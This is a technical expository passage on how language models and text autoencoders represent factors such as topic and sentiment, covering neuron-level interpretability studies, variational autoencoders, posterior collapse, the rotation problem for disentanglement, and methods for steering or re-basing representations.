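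This arrangement works well if texts rarely combine topics, because the network uses one fewer dimension and seldom makes errors as a result. But neither dimension represents a single topic. The second is positive for cooking and negative for politics, so raising it makes a text more about cooking and less about politics. With three topic directions and only two axes, any choice of axes leaves at least one topic spread over both dimensions.

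A few neurons together may still identify a feature that none of them identifies alone. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes that could use only k neurons and varied k to see how many were needed to identify each feature. They found many polysemantic neurons in the Pythia models, but also small groups of neurons from which a probe could recover a feature cleanly.

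Later work has mostly stopped assuming one concept per neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) and *NeuronScope* (2026) describe methods that can give a neuron several explanations. *NeuronScope*'s explanations predicted the neuron's activity much better than explanations written in a single pass.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports polysemanticity even in the neurons that respond most strongly to a given concept. Each concept, however, tended to produce its own range of activation, with little overlap. This is a noisy version of the packed representation from the previous section, in which one number took a different value for each combination of topic and sentiment. Someone who knows the ranges can read the concept from the neuron. But steadily raising the neuron's activation could move it from one concept's range into another's, so a higher activation need not mean more of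 any one concept.

Some neurons do encode a single coherent concept, and one can look for them without running the model on any text. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding matrix shows how much the neuron would directly raise or lower each token's score. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) reports that these effects have high kurtosis for neurons with one coherent concept, meaning that such a neuron affects a few tokens strongly and the rest weakly.

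### Small groups of neurons with large effects

The labels above come from what activates a neuron or from its weights. Experiments that change neurons while the model runs have recently given more favourable results for neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that make verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated influence, kept the top ones, and replaced the activity of each of the others with its average. Keeping about 200 neurons almost completely preserved the model's preference for the correct verb. With a sparse autoencoder, about the same number of latents was needed.

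The same experiment shows how much the choice of axes matters. Arora and colleagues also ranked the dimensions of the feed-forward blocks' outputs, which are in the basis of the residual stream. Circuits made of these dimensions were about 100 times larger than those made of neurons, even though the outputs are computed from the same neurons by one more matrix multiplication. The researchers attribute the difference to the non-linear function, which gives the neurons a privileged basis that the outputs lack.

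In a second experiment, they asked a version of the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activity of one neuron in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. In most cases, this changed the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from Austin to Texas). The neuron therefore controls one property of the answer on one kind of question. To show that it controls only that property, one would have to check how the same change affects unrelated texts.

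In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such groups without choosing the task beforehand. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts and found the five most influential neurons in every layer for each prompt. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting network of neurons into communities.

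Each community of neurons had to pass three tests on new prompts. Removing the community had to change the prediction substantially. Removing nearly all the neurons in the same layers also had to change it substantially. Keeping the community while removing the other neurons in those layers had to leave the prediction nearly intact, though the researchers always kept a few neurons that are influential on a large share of prompts.

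One community, of six neurons in six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing these neurons changed the probability of the most likely next token by an average of 0.42, from an average of 0.57. Removing all 86,016 neurons in the six layers except these six and four of the always influential neurons changed it by only 0.08.

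On a sample of 100 prompts, removing any one of the six neurons in this community made almost no difference, because the others compensated. Holding one neuron at zero would therefore not have removed the behaviour, even though the strongest neuron could reproduce most of it alone. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the text, losing a single neuron was enough to ruin the prediction.

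For 10.3% of new prompts, at least one community explained the contribution of at least one layer, compared with a random baseline of 3%. Shilov and colleagues caution that their method can miss groups because it analyzes only the last token of each prompt and depends on the data used to build the network. The small groups of neurons found so far therefore account for a modest part of what the model does. They account best for narrow, frequent patterns such as fixed phrases, punctuation and grammatical agreement.

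### Topic as the average of a text

The word "an" affects the next word, whereas the topic of a text affects word choice for pages. If part of a representation persists through a text while the words change, averaging the representations over the text should reveal it.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, did this. They took many token sequences of equal length, which they called contexts, and split the hidden state at position t of context c into four parts:

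h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average over all contexts and positions. The position part, pos(t), is the average at position t over all contexts, minus μ. The context part, ctx(c), is the average over all positions in context c, minus μ. The remainder is what is left after subtracting the other three, including information about the particular token.

In a simple example, one dimension has the values 5 and 9 for the two tokens of a text about sport, and 1 and 3 for the two tokens of a text about cooking. The overall mean is 4.5. The first position averages 3 and the second 6, so subtracting the overall mean gives position parts of −1.5 and 1.5. The sport text averages 7 and the cooking text 2, so the context parts are 2.5 and −2.5. For the first token of the sport text, the mean and the two parts add up to 4.5 − 1.5 + 2.5 = 5.5. The actual value is 5, which leaves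 a remainder of −0.5.

Song and Zhong applied this to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. The position parts trace a smooth, often spiral curve. In GPT-2, whose embeddings have 768 dimensions, this curve lies mostly within a subspace of about 11 or 12 dimensions, which the researchers computed and which are not original axes of the embedding. The context parts form clusters. In one test with 32 sequences from each of four documents, they formed four clusters, one per document.

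The clustering was measured with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With GPT-2 on web text, similarity averaged 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters. With Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, the averages were much closer, at 0.60 and 0.47.

The position and context parts of GPT-2 were also nearly at right angles, with a similarity of about 0.05, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. Ordinary training had therefore separated position quite well from whatever the context part contains. The separation was weaker in Llama 2, with similarities between 0.19 and 0.32. The separation is between subspaces, so each part can still have a component in every original dimension.

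Song and Zhong interpret the context clusters as topics. This is plausible because sequences from one document share a subject, but they also share an author, style, level of formality and recurring names. The test with four documents can't show which of these the clusters reflect. Showing that documents group by subject would require several documents on each topic, by different authors and in different styles. The researchers also didn't change the context part to see whether the model would write about something else.

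### Topic as closeness between words and texts

Theory gives an independent reason to look for topic in relations between vectors. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) studies texts generated by latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard statistical model of topics. In LDA, each text mixes a few topics, and each topic is a list of word probabilities. A sport topic, for instance, gives high probability to "goal" and "referee".

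They analysed a simplified one-layer transformer that learned to fill in missing words in such texts. Words from the same topic help to predict one another because they tend to occur in the same texts. They proved that the model can encode this relationship in either its embeddings or its attention block. In the first case, the embeddings of words from the same topic have a higher average inner product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. In the second, words from the same topic give each other more attention on average. Experiments on artificial text and on Wikipedia agreed with the theory.

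Neither result gives topic a dimension of its own. If u and v are the embeddings of "goal" and "referee", rotating both leaves their inner product unchanged:

(Ru) · (Rv) = u · v

A model could therefore learn topics perfectly, in the sense of these theorems, with no single dimension devoted to any of them. The theory covers only a very small model and text without grammar, so it shows one way topic structure can arise but doesn't establish how a large model represents it.

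Thompson and Mimno (2020), in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters*, clustered the contextual representations of individual tokens and examined the words in each cluster. With BERT and GPT-2, the clusters resembled the topics that LDA finds and were often at least as coherent. Because the vectors depend on context, "bank" could fall into different clusters in different texts. The method didn't work well with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee good topic clusters.

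The clusters depend on the distances between whole vectors, which a rotation also preserves. They show that one can read topic from the whole representation, but not whether later layers use that information or whether moving a vector from one cluster to another would change only the topic.

### How many neurons does a topic take?

Since neurons have meaningful axes, they are the most likely place to find a topic in a single original number. Shilov and colleagues found small communities related to topics, such as ones that promote vocabulary about football or abstract algebra. They asked a language model to sort one set of communities into eight classes. Topic communities made up 9.0% of the set but accounted for only 3.0% of the prompts the set explained. Because no single set explained more than 5.7% of all prompts, the topic communities explained at most about 0.2% of all prompts.

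The figure is rough because the sorting was automatic, and the researchers warn that its labels may be inaccurate or too broad. Topic could also matter more often than the figure suggests, because the tests look for cases where a small group almost fully accounts for what some layers contribute to the next token. They would miss the more common case, in which a topic makes many words slightly more likely. The football communities seem to be about football words in particular predictions, which is narrower than the topic of a text.

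Nordfors (2026), in *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, worked with much larger sets of neurons in Qwen3.8-27B. Given a short text, the model named its subject and the abstract pattern it described, such as a tipping point. Nordfors silenced the set for either the subject or the pattern by holding its neurons at zero. For a text on the collapse of ecosystems, silencing the ecology set made the model name biophysics as the subject, but it still identified the pattern as a critical phenomenon. When the tipping-point set was silenced instead, the model no longer identified the pattern but still named ecology as the subject. Silencing the same number of random neurons did not change the answers.

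This is direct evidence that removing a topic can leave another kind of meaning largely intact. But each set contains 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's total, and very few of them serve only one topic or pattern. The separation is also imperfect. With the tipping-point set silenced, the model called the subject "Ecological Nonsense" and wrote that the text's terms didn't exist in real ecology, which the scoring counted as keeping the topic. The paper demonstrates the effect on only 14 texts, and although Nordfors released the sets, he didn't describe how he found them.

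None of these studies found a single original dimension, in the residual stream or among the neurons, that encodes the topic of a text across different collections. The evidence suggests that topic is instead encoded in directions, clusters and large sets of neurons. The simplest direction for distinguishing two topics, such as sport and cooking, is the mean vector of many texts about sport minus the mean vector of many texts about cooking. That direction generally has a component in every original dimension, so moving a text's vector along it changes thousands of numbers slightly.

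## Text autoencoders with separate latent dimensions

Ordinary training spreads topic over many dimensions, so some researchers train a separate network, called an autoencoder, to represent a text with far fewer. The autoencoder compresses the text into a short list of numbers, its code, and then reconstructs the text from that code. These codes typically have between 4 and 128 dimensions. Researchers hoped that each dimension would come to represent one factor without anyone labelling the texts.

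### The variational autoencoder

The usual design is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013. It handles a text x as follows:

1. An encoder network reads x and outputs two numbers for each dimension of the code, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
2. The VAE draws the code at random around that mean, z = μ + σε, where ε comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
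3. A decoder network receives z and predicts each token of the text from z and the tokens before it.

Training adjusts both networks to maximise

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The expectation is the average log-probability that the decoder gives to the original text, so it is high when reconstruction is accurate. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's distribution for this text, q(z | x), lies from a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. The prior is normally a standard bell curve in every dimension, and the KL term is then

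½ Σ_k (μ_k² + σ_k² − log σ_k² − 1)

A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every text adds nothing to this sum, but it carries no information because it is pure noise. A dimension with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The KL term therefore penalizes storing information.

The whole objective is a lower bound on log p(x), the log-probability of the text under the model. Computing log p(x) exactly would mean integrating over every possible code (*The Principles of Diffusion Models*, 2025). The KL term also means that a code drawn from the prior should decode to a plausible sentence. A VAE without this term is a plain autoencoder, and Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017) note in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text* that such a network can't generate text from arbitrary codes.

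In 2017, Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE, which changes this objective only by multiplying the KL term by a constant β. They recommended values above 1, which penalize stored information more heavily, to encourage the network to store only the most useful factors, each along its own axis. This gave promising results on simple images. Researchers working on text mostly set β below 1, for a reason that has little to do with disentanglement.

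### Posterior collapse

VAEs for images usually have simple decoders, so the code has to carry most of the information about the image. A text decoder also receives the earlier words, which already contain much of the information about the text. *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on film reviews. The model generates words without first selecting a positive or negative sentiment, and each later word follows the sentiment of the earlier ones.

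Such a decoder gains little from a code. If every text has one of four equally common topics and the decoder already predicts text as well as possible, revealing the topic raises the log-probability of a whole text by at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, on average. Storing the topic in the code adds at least 1.39 nats to the KL term, so the objective does not improve. Weighting the KL term by β = 4 raises this minimum penalty to 5.5 nats, and storing the topic makes the objective worse. With β = 0.35, the minimum penalty falls to 0.49 nats, so storing the topic can improve the objective.

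The encoder often outputs the prior for every text and the decoder ignores the code, which researchers call posterior collapse. Besides lowering β, they prevent it by slowly raising the weight of the KL term during training, by penalising the KL term's distance from a target value C, or by penalising the KL term only above a threshold ("free bits"). These methods get information into the code but don't determine how that information is distributed across its dimensions.

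### Why unlabelled text cannot fix the axes

Let z follow a standard Gaussian distribution, and let the decoder give text x the probability p(x | z). Take any rotation R and define a new code z′ = Rz, with a new decoder that first undoes the rotation:

p′(x | z′) = p(x | Rᵀz′)

The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on a vector's length, which R preserves, so z′ has the same distribution as z. Substituting z = Rᵀz′ gives

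∫ p′(x | z′) p(z′) dz′ = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz = p(x)

The two models give every text the same probability, so no amount of unlabelled text can provide evidence for one over the other. But if the old code stored topic and sentiment separately and R is the 45-degree rotation used earlier, each number in the new code mixes the two properties.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the same problem arises for any prior over two or more independent, continuous dimensions, Gaussian or not. For each such prior, infinitely many one-to-one maps f from codes to codes leave the distribution unchanged but entangle the dimensions, so that almost everywhere, changing any one entry of a code z changes all the entries of f(z). One way to build such a map is to stretch each dimension until it follows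 a bell curve, rotate, and undo the stretching. A method that sees only the texts can't tell z from f(z), so whatever code it finds must be entangled with respect to at least one of them.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible dataset and model. A method can still work if its built-in biases happen to suit the data, and an ordinary VAE has a slight bias of this kind. Its encoder adds independent noise to each dimension. If the noise levels differ, a rotated code would need correlated noise, which the encoder can't produce. This favours some axes over others, but which ones depends on how precisely the decoder needs each number, so they won't necessarily be topic and sentiment.

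To test how much such preferences help, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs on seven simple image datasets. They compared six objectives, including β-VAE, at six strengths each, with 50 random seeds per setting. The choice of objective explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the seed, and differences in seed often made a run with poor settings score higher than one with good settings.

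They also found no way to tell, without labels, which VAE runs happened to disentangle well. Reconstruction error and the KL term were poor predictors. Copying the best settings from another dataset, judged by the same score, matched or beat a randomly chosen model 59% of the time. They found no reliable evidence that a more disentangled code lets a classifier learn from fewer examples, though they caution that few of their codes were well disentangled.

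Extra information can distinguish a code from its rotated version. Topic labels do this directly. Locatello and colleagues also suggest grouped examples, interaction with the environment, and data whose statistics change over time.

Grouped examples could be pairs of texts on the same topic with different sentiments. In the code (t, s), the first number is the same for both texts in a pair. In the rotated code (a, b), both numbers differ within a pair, so a method that looks for a shared number can reject the rotated code. With more than two factors, such pairs separate the shared factor from the rest but may leave the rest mixed.

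Differences in statistics between sources can rule out the rotated code because they change the correlation between its dimensions. Suppose topic t and sentiment s are independent in both newspaper articles and social media posts. Both have variance 1 in the articles, but in the posts the variance of sentiment is 4 while that of topic is still 1. The covariance of a and b is (var t − var s)/2, which is 0 for the articles and −1.5 for the posts. Requiring the dimensions to be uncorrelated in both sources therefore rules out the rotated code. If both variances had grown by the same factor, a and b would be uncorrelated in the posts too, and the requirement would not rule it out.

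### Artificial sentences with known factors

Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, brought the image methods to text. They first checked the scores themselves, by constructing codes that were ideal from the start. Each "sentence" in this check had four letters, and each letter had 20 variants, such as A1 to A20. One code gave each letter a dimension of its own, and the other gave each letter two. As percentages, the scores were:

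| Score | One dimension per factor | Two dimensions per factor |
|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | 100 | 100 |
| Kim and Mnih | 100 | 100 |
| Modularity | 100 | 100 |
| DCI | 66.47 | 63.45 |
| MIG | 81.05 | 5.73 |
| SAP | 4.68 | 3.98 |

MIG falls sharply because the second-best dimension is now nearly as informative as the best, as happened earlier with the copied topic dimension. SAP is below 5% even for the code with one dimension per factor, so a low SAP on real text is only weak evidence of a bad code.

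Zhang and colleagues built two training datasets, YNOC and POS. Each YNOC sentence states a year, a name, an occupation and a city, using one of three templates such as "in Y, N was a/an O in C". With 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations and 30 cities, this makes 720,000 sentences. POS has about 2.9 million sentences, generated from a small grammar with at most five words for each part of speech. Each part of speech is a factor, and its value is the particular noun, verb or adjective in the sentence. POS is the harder test because some sentences lack some factors, and a sentence with two nouns has no single value for "noun". Neither dataset varies topic in the ordinary sense. The researchers deliberately left meaning out of POS because it may involve several dimensions at once.

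They trained a plain autoencoder, a VAE, β-VAEs with β of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and two other variants, CCI-VAE and MAT-VAE. CCI-VAE holds the KL term near a target C. MAT-VAE adds a penalty that encourages sparse codes, with most entries close to zero. All were small recurrent networks with a code of 4 dimensions for YNOC and 8 for POS. Each result is the average of five runs from different random starting weights.

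The ordinary VAE collapsed on both datasets. On YNOC, its KL term was 0.02 nats and its reconstruction loss was 13.48 nats. A random choice among 720,000 sentences has an entropy of log 720,000 = 13.49 nats, so the decoder had learned the dataset about as well as possible without using the code. The β-VAE with β = 0.2 stored 4.25 nats in its code, but this reduced the reconstruction loss by only 3.76 nats. In all five runs it used a single dimension for four factors, so no choice of axes could separate them.

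Other settings used more dimensions, but no method was best overall. Average scores differed little between methods, while scores varied a lot between runs of the same method, as Locatello and colleagues had found for images. The sparser of the two MAT-VAEs ranked in the top three seven times across the six scores on YNOC, but once on POS, less often than the plain autoencoder.

Attaching the code to the word vector at every decoding step, instead of only using the code to set the decoder's starting state, raised the average number of dimensions in use on POS from 2.2 to 4.0 and generally improved the scores.

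Finally, they tested control on the four-letter sentences. They took the codes of two sentences and changed the first code into the second one dimension at a time. With the ideal code, each dimension changed one letter. With the VAE that did best on Higgins and colleagues' score, the first dimension changed the first letter, and the other three changed nothing. With the VAE that did best on MIG, the first dimension changed two letters, and the other three again changed nothing. These are single examples, but the task is about as easy as one could devise, with four independent factors and no grammar.

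### A sentiment dimension that resisted control

Xu, Cheung and Cao (2020), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, found a more promising dimension in a recurrent β-VAE trained on real Yelp restaurant reviews with an 80-dimensional code. They chose β = 0.35 after reading samples, because larger values gave stock outputs like "Great!" and "Terrible!". They also trained the encoder more aggressively than the decoder to keep the code informative. One dimension alone predicted whether a review was positive or negative with about 75% accuracy, while the others stayed near chance (50%).

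The researchers encoded reviews, changed the sentiment dimension, and decoded the result. A separate classifier judged whether the sentiment had flipped. BLEU, which measures overlap in words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100, showed how much of the original remained. Moving the dimension by one standard deviation flipped 27% of the reviews, with a BLEU of 28. Moving it by two flipped 57%, with a BLEU of 12. At the most extreme value seen in training, 88% flipped, but BLEU was below 5. At that value, a complaint about a pizza without toppings became praise for the service and for food that was "top notch in charlotte". Sentiment could be read from the dimension and controlled by moving it far enough, but other content also changed at every setting tested.

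A low BLEU is partly unavoidable, since changing a review's sentiment requires changing some words. Sentences people wrote for the same task had a BLEU of 25, and a similar classifier judged that 70% of them flipped the sentiment. Changing the dimension preserved far less of the content than people did, at any strength that reliably flipped sentiment.

Xu and colleagues traced the failure to "latent vacancy". The decoder learns only from the encoder's codes for real texts, and these codes may leave large parts of the latent space empty. Suppose the codes for complaints cluster around (−1, 2) and the codes for praise around (1, −2). The first number then predicts sentiment perfectly, but changing it alone moves a complaint to (1, 2), where there are no codes from training texts and the decoder's output is unpredictable. Turning the complaint into praise requires changing both numbers.

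They offered two kinds of evidence. They estimated how densely the training codes fill the space, then compared the density at the codes of 1,000 test reviews before and after the change. Bigger changes moved the codes into emptier regions. They also mapped the shape of the occupied region with a method that joins clusters of nearby points. The region formed a single connected piece for a VAE trained on images of handwritten characters, but broke into many pieces for the text VAE at every scale they tried. This comparison used only the first 16 of the 80 dimensions, so it gives an incomplete picture of the space.

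### Filling the space with a simplex

Their remedy, CP-VAE, divides the code into two blocks. One block of 16 dimensions is for the broad factors and the other, with 64, holds the details needed to reconstruct the sentence. The mean of the 16-dimensional block must be a weighted average of K learned vectors,

μ = p₁e₁ + … + p_K e_K

where the weights p are positive and sum to 1. The permitted means form a simplex, which for K = 3 is a triangle with a learned vector at each corner. Steering means replacing the block with one of the corners.

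Two terms added to the objective make a text's position in the triangle carry information about the text. The first pushes the corner vectors to be at right angles and equally long. If each has squared length α, then the squared length of μ is α Σ p_i², which is at least α/K, so the KL term can't reach zero. The encoder could still give every text the same weights, and the code would then carry no information. The second term prevents this by making each text's weights differ from those of randomly chosen texts, which spreads the texts over the triangle. When either term was removed, only 11% to 12% of reviews flipped.

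With both, CP-VAE flipped 60% of the reviews at a BLEU of 34. In the earlier model, moving the single dimension by two standard deviations flipped about as many, but at a BLEU of 12. The estimated density of CP-VAE's codes hardly changed after steering, which fits the vacancy account, though the two models also differ in other ways.

The method uses some outside information. Its 16-dimensional block receives the average of the sentence's pretrained GloVe word vectors. When Xu and colleagues instead fed it the raw text through a recurrent encoder, every text ended up at the same corner. They also needed ten positive and ten negative sentences to find out which corner was which. This small amount of supervision is consistent with the theorem that some preference has to come from outside the texts.

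CP-VAE was also compared with systems trained on sentiment labels. On Yelp, a version using BERT sentence vectors flipped the sentiment of 55% of reviews, with a BLEU of 48. The strongest competing system, which used labels and a pretrained GPT-2 decoder, flipped 86% with a BLEU of 45. In some outputs, CP-VAE changed the subject along with the sentiment. For example, it turned a complaint about rude customer service into praise for "their birthdays" and "excellent music".

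The topic experiment used AG News, a collection of short news descriptions labelled World, Sports, Business or Sci/Tech, and a CP-VAE with ten corners. All four topics appeared among the corners. The corners sorted articles by topic about as well as LDA did, with better results on World and Sci/Tech and worse results on Sports and Business.

They then switched from one topic's corner to another's in the middle of a sentence. After an opening about American basketball players winning gold in Athens, a switch to Business made the sentence end "with a surge in crude oil prices". When they switched a report on a tiny fuel cell to World, the cell became "aimed at ending a standoff with North Korea". In these examples the new topic took over without breaking the grammar, which is a form of control, but the effect was unreliable. Five of the twelve switches listed in the paper's appendix show no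 trace of the new topic, and in two of those the sentence is identical to the one produced without the switch. They didn't measure how often a switch succeeded or what else it changed.

The K corner vectors can point in any directions within the 16-dimensional block, as long as they stay at right angles to one another, so a corner is not a single dimension of the code. Instead, the weights p have individual meanings, and the network computes the block from them.

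### Codes trained with labels or with an adversary

If unlabelled text can't fix the axes, researchers can assign them with labels. Hu and colleagues did this in 2017 by adding a labelled code c to a VAE's ordinary code z. One entry of c stood for sentiment and another part for tense. They trained the model on 1.4 million sentences from film reviews, each at most 15 words long.

A separate classifier, trained for each labelled factor, checked the generator's output. If the latent code specified a positive sentence and the classifier labelled the result negative, training adjusted the generator's weights to correct this. Gradients normally can't pass through the choice of a word, so during this step the classifier received a blend of word vectors, weighted by the generator's probabilities. The classifiers could learn from separate datasets, which helped because no dataset had labels for both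 sentiment and tense.

Training c to control sentiment doesn't stop it from changing other attributes of the sentence, so Hu and colleagues added a loss term that requires the encoder to recover z from the generated sentence. If changing c from negative to positive also altered the subject of the sentence, the encoder would recover a different z and the loss would rise. This term is an early attempt to train for isolation as well as control.

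With 2,837 labelled sentences, the generated text had the requested sentiment 85% of the time, according to a classifier that is about 90% accurate. With 250 labelled sentences the figure was 71%, and with only a list of 2,700 labelled words it was 70%. A previous method of training with labels scored between three and four percentage points lower in each case.

The evidence for isolation is a set of sentence pairs. With the additional term, changing sentiment turned "the film is strictly routine!" into "the film is full of imagination." Without it, "the acting is bad." became "the movie is so much fun.", which also changed the subject from the acting to the whole film. The paper also gives examples of failures, where changing sentiment produced garbled or unrelated sentences, but it doesn't report how often the changes succeeded or failed.

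*Learning Interpretable and Discrete Representations with Adversarial Training for Unsupervised Text Classification* (Wang, Lee and Chen, 2020) assigned dimensions to topic without labels. Its system, TIGAN, generates a text from a topic code (one entry is 1 and the rest are 0) and 200 random numbers for variation within the topic. A generator network turns these into a bag of words, a list of the words that occur, ignoring their order. A second network is trained to distinguish these bags from those of real texts, while the generator is trained to produce bags that the second network classifies as real. A third network is trained to recover the topic code from the bag, so each entry must recognisably affect the choice of words.

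The third network can then classify real texts. When it had one entry for each human category in the dataset, its entries matched the categories of 84% of AG News articles and 85% of short encyclopedia descriptions, compared with 71% and 69% for LDA with the same number of topics. On Stack Overflow titles, replacing TIGAN's classifier, which uses pretrained word vectors, with a plain linear one raised accuracy from 47% to 64%. The same change lowered accuracy on AG News from 84% to 73%. The assumptions built into the network therefore strongly affected which topics it found, as one would expect from the theorem.

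Each entry of this code controls the topic of the output. To show that topic was also separate from the rest, Wang and colleagues generated texts with the same random numbers but different topic entries, and found that the texts shared almost no words. This is weak evidence of separation, because it doesn't show that anything recognisable, such as tone or tense, stayed the same when the topic changed. A bag of words also loses most grammar, and a separate recurrent network had to turn the bags into sentences.

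### Transformer-based text autoencoders

Optimus (2020) was the first large text VAE made of transformers, with BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) notes that most transformer VAEs for text still use a Gaussian prior because it is convenient to optimise and sample from. Better encoders and decoders don't remove the rotation problem that comes with this prior.

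Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LangVAE and LangSpace*, greatly reduced the computation needed to build such models. LangVAE keeps both the encoder and decoder language models frozen and trains only the connections to a 128-dimensional code. A learned matrix turns the code into additional entries in the decoder's attention memory, where a transformer stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. The decoder attends to these entries as it would to a prompt. Increasing one dimension of the code shifts each added entry by a fixed amount, and the frozen decoder generates text from the shifted entries. With decoders of three to seven billion parameters, the trained part averaged less than 5% of the size of the underlying models.

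They trained many combinations on about 12,500 short science explanations, such as "animals require food to survive". Reconstruction was good in the best cases. BERT with GPT-2, the smallest pair, reached a BLEU of 0.84 out of 1 when the encoder also received labels for who does what in the sentence. Disentanglement was less impressive. The combinations with BERT or Flan-T5 as the encoder scored from 0.43 to 0.62 on the metric of Higgins and colleagues, where 1 is perfect. Adding the labels raised this score in four of these eight combinations and lowered it in the other four. The test sample had only 200 sentences, some of them from the training set, so small differences mean little.

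A larger decoder didn't reliably help either. With a BERT encoder and no labels, the score was 0.46 for GPT-2, 0.62 for Llama and 0.51 for Mistral, the largest of the three. Sentences decoded from points between two codes have clearly become more fluent since 2020. On a path from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive", all ten intermediate steps decoded to grammatical sentences, such as "animals require water to live". However, this path changes the whole code at once and runs between two real sentences, which is easier than moving one dimension to unfamiliar values.

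Another approach builds the missing preference into the transformer's structure. Attention uses keys to select information and values to pass it on. *Exploiting Inductive Bias in Transformers for Unsupervised Disentanglement of Syntax and Semantics* describes QKVAE, whose decoder computes its keys from one latent variable and its values from another. The first is meant to store syntax and the second meaning, without parse trees or pairs of paraphrases. Even if this worked perfectly, it would only separate two blocks of numbers, and topic and sentiment would share a block because both are part of meaning.

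To address the empty regions they found, Xu and colleagues suggested replacing the fixed Gaussian with a better prior. *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) does this in a model that compresses the hidden states of a frozen language model. Its prior is a diffusion model, which generates codes by gradually removing noise and is trained jointly with the encoder and decoder. The decoder also receives slightly noisy codes during training, so it learns to handle codes close to real ones. This should make small changes to a code safer, but it does not give individual dimensions a particular meaning, since neither the learned prior nor the noise ties a dimension to a factor.

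Fleuret's Free Transformer shows that latent variables can be useful in full-sized language models of 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. During training, an encoder reads the whole text and produces 16 bits for every token, which enter the decoder at its middle layer. During generation, random bits replace them. The model can then fix some property of the text in advance instead of inferring it from the words it has already generated. It improved substantially on several benchmarks.

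A small experiment showed what such a code stores. Each training sequence was a row of 64 underscores containing a block of eight identical letters at a random position, with exclamation marks scattered across the row as noise. A prompt named the letter. When Fleuret allowed the code 1/64 of a bit per token without penalty, the model didn't use the code. At 1/8 of a bit, the code stored only the position of the block. With a larger allowance it also stored the noise, and with an even larger one it copied the whole sequence, which ruined generation from random bits. The right capacity separated an important factor from incidental detail without labels. But each sequence had only one important factor, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would separate two such factors from each other.

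Discrete codes like these have been gaining popularity, and Jeffares and Liu (2025), in *An Introduction to Discrete Variational Autoencoders*, mention text as a natural use for them. Although bits can't be rotated, different pairs of independent bits can encode the same two factors. Let topic t and sentiment s be independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Instead of (t, s), a model could store u = t and v, where v is 0 if t and s are equal and 1 if they differ. The bits u and v are also independent fair coin tosses, and together they determine both factors. But flipping u while holding v fixed changes both the topic, from cooking to sport, and the sentiment.

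## Changing the basis of a trained model's representations

A text autoencoder needs a new code and a new decoder. It takes less work to leave a trained model unchanged and convert its vectors into new coordinates. A matrix R turns a vector x into p = Rx, and each entry of p is a new dimension. If R has an inverse D, the conversion loses no information, because x = Dp recovers the original vector.

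Each new dimension then has two directions. Row k of R computes the value of entry k, and column k of D is the vector to add to x to raise entry k by 1. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, call R the reading map and D the writing map. The two directions are the same only if the new axes are at right angles and have unit length. Changing a single entry is ordinary steering along a column of D, so its effect depends on the choice of axes.

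### An axis for each category of word

In *Changing the Basis of Contextual Representations with Explicit Semantics*, Ficsor and Berend (2021) named their axes in advance. They used 45 broad categories, called "supersenses", from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. Examples are noun.person, noun.body and verb.motion. They ran BERT and similar models on texts in which people had labelled the sense of each word, and averaged each word's contextual representations over the last four layers.

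They first whitened the vectors, which means transforming them so that the dimensions are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. For every dimension and category, they then compared the dimension's values for words in the category with its values for all other words. If each group follows a bell curve, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the Hellinger distance H between the groups is given by

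H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

H is 0 if the two curves coincide and approaches 1 as they separate. It is 0.63 when both standard deviations are 1 and the means are 2 apart.

These distances fill a matrix with a row for each dimension and a column for each category. Ficsor and Berend scaled every column to sum to 1 and made an entry negative where words in the category have the lower mean. Multiplying a whitened vector by this matrix gives 45 numbers, one for each category. After an adjustment for how common each category is, the category with the largest number is the predicted supersense.

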